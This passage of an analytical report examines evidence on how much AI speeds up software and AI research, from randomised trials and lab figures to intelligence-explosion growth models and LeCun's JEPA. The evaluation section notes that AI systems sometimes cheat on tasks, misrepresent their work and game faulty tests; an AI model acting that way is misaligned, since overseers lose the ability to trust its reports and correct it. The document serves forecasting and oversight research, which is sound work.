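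Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise choose AI for the tasks it suits, and nobody could separate its effect from that choice. The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with early-2025 tools. The developers also had limited experience with those tools and already knew the code thoroughly. Their misjudgement is still relevant because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

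METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably saves the most time, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are likely to be too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made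 recruitment harder too. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so their reported hours were hard to interpret.

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like the developers' normal work. It could also assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none. This would prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users would refuse to join.

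### Output in a company and in the software market

Company records avoid the problem of refusals because they cover people's ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version.

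The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels. But the raw increase also reflects other changes at the company, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

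That figure depends on the method, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The estimated gain was 42% when modeled as a single average step after adoption, and 22% with controls for each calendar month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They may be right, but the data can't fully separate the effect of practice from those of better models and other changes at the company.

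Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The gain was 44% in newer codebases but only 12% in those begun before 2022, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The smaller gain in older codebases fits METR's first trial, whose developers also worked on mature projects.

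The extra code created more review work. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each developer undid more changes than before, but output grew faster, so the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Monthly spending on the main coding tool also rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times.

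Pull requests don't measure how much the code achieves. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that also measured software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A release needs testing and decisions as well as code. Writing more software also doesn't increase the number of people looking for it, so downloads may understate the value of the extra releases.

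### Research by AI agents

Writing software is only part of AI research, so some tests give agents a research problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may favour their own approach to a question, though they are also best placed to judge whether an experiment answers it.

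AI agents do better when success is easy to score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises test results that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but solved few complex debugging problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of both companies, adds that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It also reports that AI systems working alone have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, and that an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

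AI's research judgement also shows signs of progress. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But choosing well between next steps is easier than noticing that the whole project is aimed at the wrong question, and Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to that harder skill.

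The clearest measurement of a direct contribution to AI development dates from May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs, tests them and modifies the best ones, had sped up an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google could measure the saving on its own machines, so nobody had to estimate what people would have done without AI. The saving is small compared with ordinary progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they gain 1% in a little over three days. AI can therefore improve AI development, but a noticeable acceleration would take many such improvements, or much larger ones.

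### What the laboratories report

Leading AI companies have far better data on their own research than outsiders do, and they have begun to publish some of it. Anthropic published its code figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and its estimate of how much research Claude "led" in September. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

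| Reported figure | What it means | Who judged it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Share of the code that Anthropic accepts into its projects | Anthropic | The rule for code that people and AI wrote together, and a sample of changes |
| 8 times as much code (April to June 2026) | Lines merged per contributor per day, relative to 2021–2024 | Anthropic | A check of whether new lines do as much as old ones |
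| 4 times the output (March 2026) | Median of estimates by Anthropic's staff | The staff themselves | Timed tasks with and without AI |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision | Anthropic's own models | The rating rules and a random sample of rated work |
| Automated research intern (September 2026) | Well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | New tasks chosen by outsiders, and a record of human help |
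| "Well short" of a doubling (April 2026) | Effect of AI on the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress | Anthropic | The method, which is not public |

We can roughly check the two code figures against each other. If contributors merge eight times as much code and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, they still write 1.6 times as much by hand as they did before. That is hard to believe, since programmers now write very little code by hand. Claude's share would have to be at least 87.5% for handwritten code not to have grown. "Over 80%" is consistent with that, but the count may also miss some of Claude's code, or the two figures may cover different projects.

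Anthropic delegated much more research to Claude between March and August 2026, as the share Claude led rose from about 1% to 26%. This increase is weak evidence of how much faster research became. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes a lot of time. To check the model's ratings, human experts could rate a sample of the work without seeing them, and Anthropic could publish how often the ratings agreed.

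OpenAI's claim about its AI intern is mainly about capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The time such an agent saves depends on whether someone has to watch it for hours to know when to step in.

OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures an input to research, and without the starting share, readers can't tell whether it went from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much labs spend running AI for their own research.

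Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff reported very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on self-reports, produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's staff use stronger tools and know them better, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to take either estimate at face value.

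### From eight times the code to the pace of research

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and its denial of a doubled pace look contradictory, but the chain from code to progress can reconcile them. Kwa worked through the steps in a personal analysis from July 2026, with which some of his colleagues disagree. He treats research output as a product of two ingredients:

> output = codeᵝ × other workᵝ′, where β′ = 1 − β

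If the amount of code is multiplied by M and the amount of other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by Mᵝ, where β (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, research output is multiplied by about 2.83.

This formula gives a higher estimate than the one for a fixed job. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions and had spent half their time on each, instant coding would at most double both. An eightfold increase therefore means that their mix of work now includes far more code. They may be using code in place of other effort, such as by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Or much of the new code may have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand.

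His estimate depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so to produce eight times the code they would have had to become about 23 times faster at it. If code is a good replacement, they will have moved time towards coding, and becoming about five times faster would have been enough. The two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions.

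The quality of the code is a bigger uncertainty. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa thinks a 2.5-fold increase in research output, roughly, is a reasonable central estimate. He also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83 would become 3.22.

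To get from research output to the pace of progress, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

> pace = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

If researchers accomplish 2.83 times as much with the same compute, then the pace rises by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace would require them to accomplish 3.5 times as much. Kwa kept β at 0.5 for simplicity, but its value is uncertain, and it affects the result more than how well code replaces other work. The next table shows the results for different values of β, with his other assumptions unchanged.

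| Time spent coding before AI | Output if code rose 8 times | Pace | Output if code rose 4.4 times | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Only one of the six cases reaches a doubling, so the eightfold increase is compatible with Anthropic's statement. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are guesses too, and giving compute more weight would lower every figure for pace. Anthropic also made its statement in April, in the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, before most of the quarter in which code output reached eight times its old level. Output had been 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, so a similar assessment today could come out higher.

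Growth in compute makes it harder to measure how much AI speeds up research. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling compute multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.6 without any help from AI. An outsider who saw a laboratory's models improving 1.6 times as fast as before could not tell from that alone whether the cause was more compute or research done by AI.

### Better measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements, several of which bear on the weak points in the chain.

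| Quantity | Proposed measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | How researchers divide their hours between doing research, directing AI and checking its work | Hours don't show the quality of the work |
| Time saved | Results on the same tasks from AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and people chosen |
| Research output | Share of sampled AI-generated code and analyses with defects, by severity and amount of human review | People disagree about what counts as a defect in research |
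| Rate of AI progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | It doesn't show what caused the fall |

None of these measures is enough alone. If efficiency rose faster than before while researchers spent their time checking AI's work and defects stayed rare, the case that AI was responsible would be fairly strong. It would be much weaker if the company had also tripled its experimental compute.

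Some simpler indicators can mislead. Automation may lead a company to hire more researchers rather than fewer, as long as some steps still need people, because AI makes each person's contribution more valuable. Compute's share of the research budget should rise with automation, but it also rises when the company does a larger training run.

Even with a good measurement, someone has to decide what level should count as a warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its automation figures would trigger limits. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. That is a sensible point at which to reconsider, but a company could pass it without doubling its research pace if the remaining work went no faster.

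Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities from public sources, such as headcounts and the use of AI in open-source projects. Sarma and colleagues expect these estimates to be far less reliable than monitoring inside the laboratories. As a compromise, companies could let independent groups run surveys and inspect samples under a common procedure. This would prevent companies from picking their own definitions and make results easier to compare.

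Measuring how research output affects progress requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams get, then compare what they achieve. AI agents could supply the extra labour, since people are expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be opinions, but if most expected little from extra researchers without extra compute, AI that only adds labour would speed up progress much less than its share of the work suggests.

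## Testing whether automated research would keep accelerating

An AI system that made research three times faster would give AI progress a single large boost. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement must also bring the next one sooner. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good thought this would happen once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

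Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, worked out the arithmetic of this idea in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years and AI systems do all the work of improving them. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ... never exceeds four, so computers would become infinitely fast within four years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes the infinite result, but a model can still describe several real doublings before it breaks down.

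Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, progress will slow down even as the researchers get faster.

### The growth model

Economists who study innovation use a formula that allows for this. Applied to AI software, it is:

> dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much a fixed stock of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort brings the same percentage gain every year. If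 β is 1, the percentage gain from constant effort halves each time A doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ > β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

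The next table uses β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| λ | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1.0 | same as the last | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold in every row, so progress continues when r is below 1, but it slows down even though AI does all the work.

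The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so we can't predict a date from an estimate of r alone. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the same as when r is 1.2 in the table.

Full automation could also bring a one-off jump in the pace of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to attempt a research task with a time limit of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software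 intelligence explosion be?*, model this initial speed-up separately from r and from the distance to the limits of software, which matters because a big jump could quickly deliver several years' worth of advances even if progress then slowed.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from a period when people did the work. If software improves at a steady rate, the model implies that r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

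Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the returns could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, says that both papers draw heavily on estimates Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they aren't independent measurements.

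*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives newer figures for three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, and it does so narrowly. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

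One weakness of these estimates is that they measure research effort by the number of people who had published papers in an area. If the area was drawn too narrowly, the count missed contributors from neighbouring fields, which could make the estimates too high or too low. Another weakness is that A stands for training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much each one costs to run.

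The number of chips also grew over the same years, so some of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more computing power. Chan and colleagues' averages across the three areas, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, suggest this happened. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because colleagues get in each other's way. The estimates also err in the other direction. Most leave out improvements in post-training and harnesses, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

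What researchers choose to measure affects the answer as much as their statistical methods do. Cunningham and colleagues make a quick estimate from recent growth rates. Staff numbers and chips at the leading companies have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume research effort has too. They therefore count experimental compute as part of research effort, unlike Ho and Whitfill. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' method to several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

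| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining in general | 1.0 |
| 6 times | Benchmark performance | 1.6 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Research effort probably grew faster across all stages than in pretraining alone, so the bottom row is likely too high. But r could be above or below 1 depending on how progress is measured, so a value quoted without its measure doesn't establish which.

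### Experiments need compute

The step from better software to more research effort assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even if they share the same chips. Experiments already use most of the available computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula like this:

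> pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities are multiples of today's level. If ρ (rho) is positive, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If ρ is negative, compute sets a ceiling on the speed-up. When ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on today's chips would speed up software progress about 30 times, according to Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. At the same ρ, a thousand times the labour would speed it up about 10 times. The ceiling falls to 4 times when ρ is −0.5 and 2 times when ρ is −1. Progress could still be extraordinary over a decade with a ceiling of 30, but a ceiling of 2 would rule out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

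In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate from data on leading AI companies whether labour can replace compute in AI research, and the two versions of their model disagree. In the basic version, it can. The other version counts only experiments that keep pace with the size of the largest models, and in it more labour is of little use without more compute, so better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its biggest training run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the biggest run becomes twice as powerful, but an experiment at a hundredth of the new scale takes as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 100.

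One reply to the concern that compute would bottleneck automated research is that compute per researcher has already changed by several orders of magnitude, and progress should have stalled if the two inputs had to stay in proportion. This answers the concern about a simple ceiling on compute, but works less well for a shortage of near-frontier experiments, which have always been scarce. A better reply is that developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and a large AI workforce could improve those predictions or design experiments that waste less compute.

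Findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments can miss the ideas that help most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Reality is probably somewhere between this case and the usual assumption that algorithmic quality and compute multiply. This dependence on scale has more evidence behind it than any other limit on a software loop, and it could stop acceleration even if the historical r is well above 1.

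### Ideas that get harder to find

In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. β already measures this trend, which people often raise as an objection to r > 1. It is a separate objection only if ideas will get harder to find faster than they did in the years used to estimate β.

Automated research might stop accelerating if the present way of building AI has a limit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the loop amplifies itself when the boost that better AI gives to later research is larger than the rate at which research gets harder. In the paper's main example, that rate is 2 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the level of capability and 1 is the most that the present approach can reach. If the boost is 5, it is two and a half times that rate at x = 0, equal to it at x = 0.6, and half of it at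 x = 0.8. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 for illustration, so in this case acceleration would carry AI past AGI but fade before superintelligence. He has no data to set any of these numbers, but the example shows how an intelligence explosion could begin and then end well short of superintelligence, unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit efficiency gains, just as they limit the time AI saves on a whole job, so a burst of progress on the easy parts of training would soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI helps most with work that is easy to check. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have shown mathematically that explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if developers automate software and hardware research fast enough. Nobody has data on which tasks will take longest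 to automate.

### Time to train each new model

Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, and adding more AI researchers doesn't let them learn from a model before it exists. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord expects the generation time to fall towards machine speeds and then stop falling. Progress would accelerate during the fall, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and level off as software neared its limits.

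Development cycles also limit growth in Burtsev's model, where research on an enormous scale can multiply an initial improvement only once per cycle. If the boost is 1.5 times the hardening and a cycle lasts six months, the improvement grows by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months.

The delay from training runs also matters in forecasts that never reach infinity. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with the average of Ho and Whitfill's values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Software efficiency would then double every two weeks. If every gain had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would need to be about 100 times as efficient as its predecessor to keep that pace. That is hard to imagine, although developers could pass on some gains sooner by improving a finished model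 in post-training or running it on faster code. More efficient training could also shorten the runs.

The starting speed in this calculation is also uncertain. If efficiency now triples each year instead of growing about sixfold, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold acceleration takes about 29 months.

### Evaluation that keeps up with ability

AI researchers need to know which of their changes helped. This is easy when the aim is to reach a given prediction error with less compute, because a program can measure both. It is harder to test whether a model has better judgement or reports its own work honestly. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. If a company used faulty tests to choose its next model, automated research would find better ways to pass the tests,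 and the company might not notice that its models had stopped improving.

Burtsev's model includes this as the share of potential gains that survives checking and reaches the next system. If the full boost is 1.5 times the hardening, the loop amplifies itself only when that share is more than two-thirds. Human reviewers could keep the share high at first, then become the bottleneck as the volume of AI-generated research rises.

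The usual reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check, so the loop could run even if evaluation fails in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. But then the acceleration might stay narrow, with rapid gains in mathematics and software and slow gains in messier work. By contrast, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks instead of superhuman at a few. Very high scores on mathematics tests in 2026 fit a narrow acceleration better. Narrow gains could still spread, for instance if an automated researcher found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

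### Chips and the money for them

Designing and building a new generation of chips takes years, and Ord estimates that a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology is decades away. A software loop can run without new chips because it uses the ones a company already has. Slow chip production would slow the loop only if experiments needed more compute than those chips provide.

Revenue also creates slower economic loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops are added together, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. A software loop of 0.7 would fade by itself, but economic loops of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1. Politics can weaken the economic loops. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in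 the first three months of 2026.

### Thorstad's and Naam's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, is a strong assumption. He is right about the burden, because an explosion requires every constraint on growth to stay weak through many doublings, and any one of them could stop it by becoming strong.

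Thorstad also observes that performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has risen steadily while computing power rose exponentially, so exponential growth in inputs need not produce exponential growth in intelligence. Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds.

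A rough conversion from effective compute to capability shows how large the disagreement is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute adds about 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points and took three and a half years. Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, software improvements alone would produce a slightly larger gain in about 18 months. That would be very fast, but much less dramatic than a thousandfold improvement sounds.

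Naam's doubts are about the start of the process. If he is right that AI is much weaker on real work than on benchmarks, a new model adds less to research than its scores suggest. He has also long pointed out that a chip company, with thousands of engineers and powerful computers, already outperforms any individual and designs the chips for its own next computers, yet this has not caused an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues answer that earlier technologies helped with only part of the work, whereas AI could take over an ever larger share. This is a fair reply if full automation arrives. Until then, Naam's comparison holds and is a good reason not to treat today's feedback as proof of what would follow.

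### Where the two papers of September 2026 differ

Two papers from September 2026 bring much of this evidence together. In one, Chan and colleagues find "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion driven by software and call for urgent preparation, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say there is no direct evidence on delays from training. Chan's co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

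Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. Their condition is a product:

> return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5. Acceleration would therefore require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The actual gain per point has been about 9% at most, based on spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points gained since February 2025.

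The gap between 9% and 15% is too narrow to rely on. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be about 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9%. With a twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range, the actual figure would be only 4%. Both figures average over two years, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones.

The papers agree that AI had not crossed the threshold but was getting closer. Chan and colleagues concentrate on what would follow full automation and how little time governments might then have. Cunningham and colleagues say more about why the loop could stall or stay narrow, and about the data that companies could publish. The agreement is not two independent findings, because Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues for their statement about the threshold, and Whitfill co-wrote both the cited paper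 and the main estimates of r.

### Experiments that would narrow r

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now inform the debate more than further analysis of old data. To measure λ, a company could have 10 copies of an agent improve one training program and 100 copies improve an identical one, with the same time and the same compute for experiments. If the larger team raised efficiency four times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. To measure β, the company could keep the number of agents fixed until efficiency had doubled. If efficiency's growth rate had fallen by 30% by then, β would be about 0.51 and, with λ at 0.6, r would be about 1.2.

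The company would need to repeat the experiment many times. If it knew only that the larger team was 3.2 to 5 times as fast, r could be anywhere from 0.97 to 1.36. A small training program might also run out of possible improvements sooner than a large one, which would make the estimate of β too high.

The dispute over compute needs a different test. A company could limit half of its research teams to very small experiments, then try every team's best ideas in a large training run. If the limited teams' ideas worked almost as well as the other teams', the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which labour needs large experiments would lose much of its support.

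A company could test how close the loop is to sustaining itself by randomly giving some teams an older model and others a newer one. At the threshold of 15% per point, a model five points ahead of another should add twice as much research effort, a difference large enough to detect. Ord also wants the leading companies to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues want to know how these companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders can't calculate how fast research effort is growing without that breakdown.

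## Assessing routes that have no trend to extend

Forecasters can debate growth rates for scaling and automated research. New learning methods, collectives of agents and brain emulation have only scattered demonstrations, so an analyst needs another procedure to assess them. The analyst names the components the route still lacks, finds the best demonstration of each, states in numbers how far each demonstration falls short of what the route requires, and checks whether anyone has made the components work together.

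The complaint that AI needs too much data is hard to check until someone attaches numbers to it. For example, in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II partly by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is about 160,000 hours of play, or 16 times as much as a professional with 10,000 hours of practice. A later system that needed only 20,000 hours would have closed most of the gap.

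The last step, getting the parts to work together at full size, is easy to forget. In 1896 Samuel Langley's unpiloted steam-powered aircraft flew about a kilometre. By 1903 wings and engines both worked, but his full-size version, with a pilot and a much better engine, crashed into the Potomac River twice that year.

### LeCun's case for a new way of learning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He thinks they lack a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if someone takes a given action. A system with a good world model can compare plans by their predicted results before acting.

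Part of his case is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes of data. That is roughly the size of the text used to train a large language model (30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each), which would take a person half a million years to read. Vision therefore supplies an enormous amount of data about the physical world, but the comparison doesn't show that intelligence depends on it, since people born blind receive far less data and still learn to reason and plan.

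LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

> (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error on each token, its chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Treating this as the model's chance of success assumes that it never recovers from a mistake, but current models often notice an error in their own reasoning or run a test that exposes it. Without any recovery, a model would need an error rate below 0.0007% per token to succeed half the time over 100,000 tokens.

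LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf, most of which is unpredictable and irrelevant. A JEPA predicts a summary instead. In V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, the training program hides large blocks of a video clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe them, and a predictor uses these to guess the embeddings of the hidden parts. Another encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the targets. Training reduces this quantity:

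> error = average distance between predicted and target embeddings, over the hidden parts

The system could reduce the error to zero without learning anything by giving every clip the same embedding. To prevent this, the training algorithm sets the target encoder's parameters to a slow-moving average of the other encoder's, instead of adjusting them directly. This works in practice, though theorists only partly understand why.

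V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Meta's researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot arm video, with the arm's movements as an extra input. The system receives a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to test many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, and plans again.

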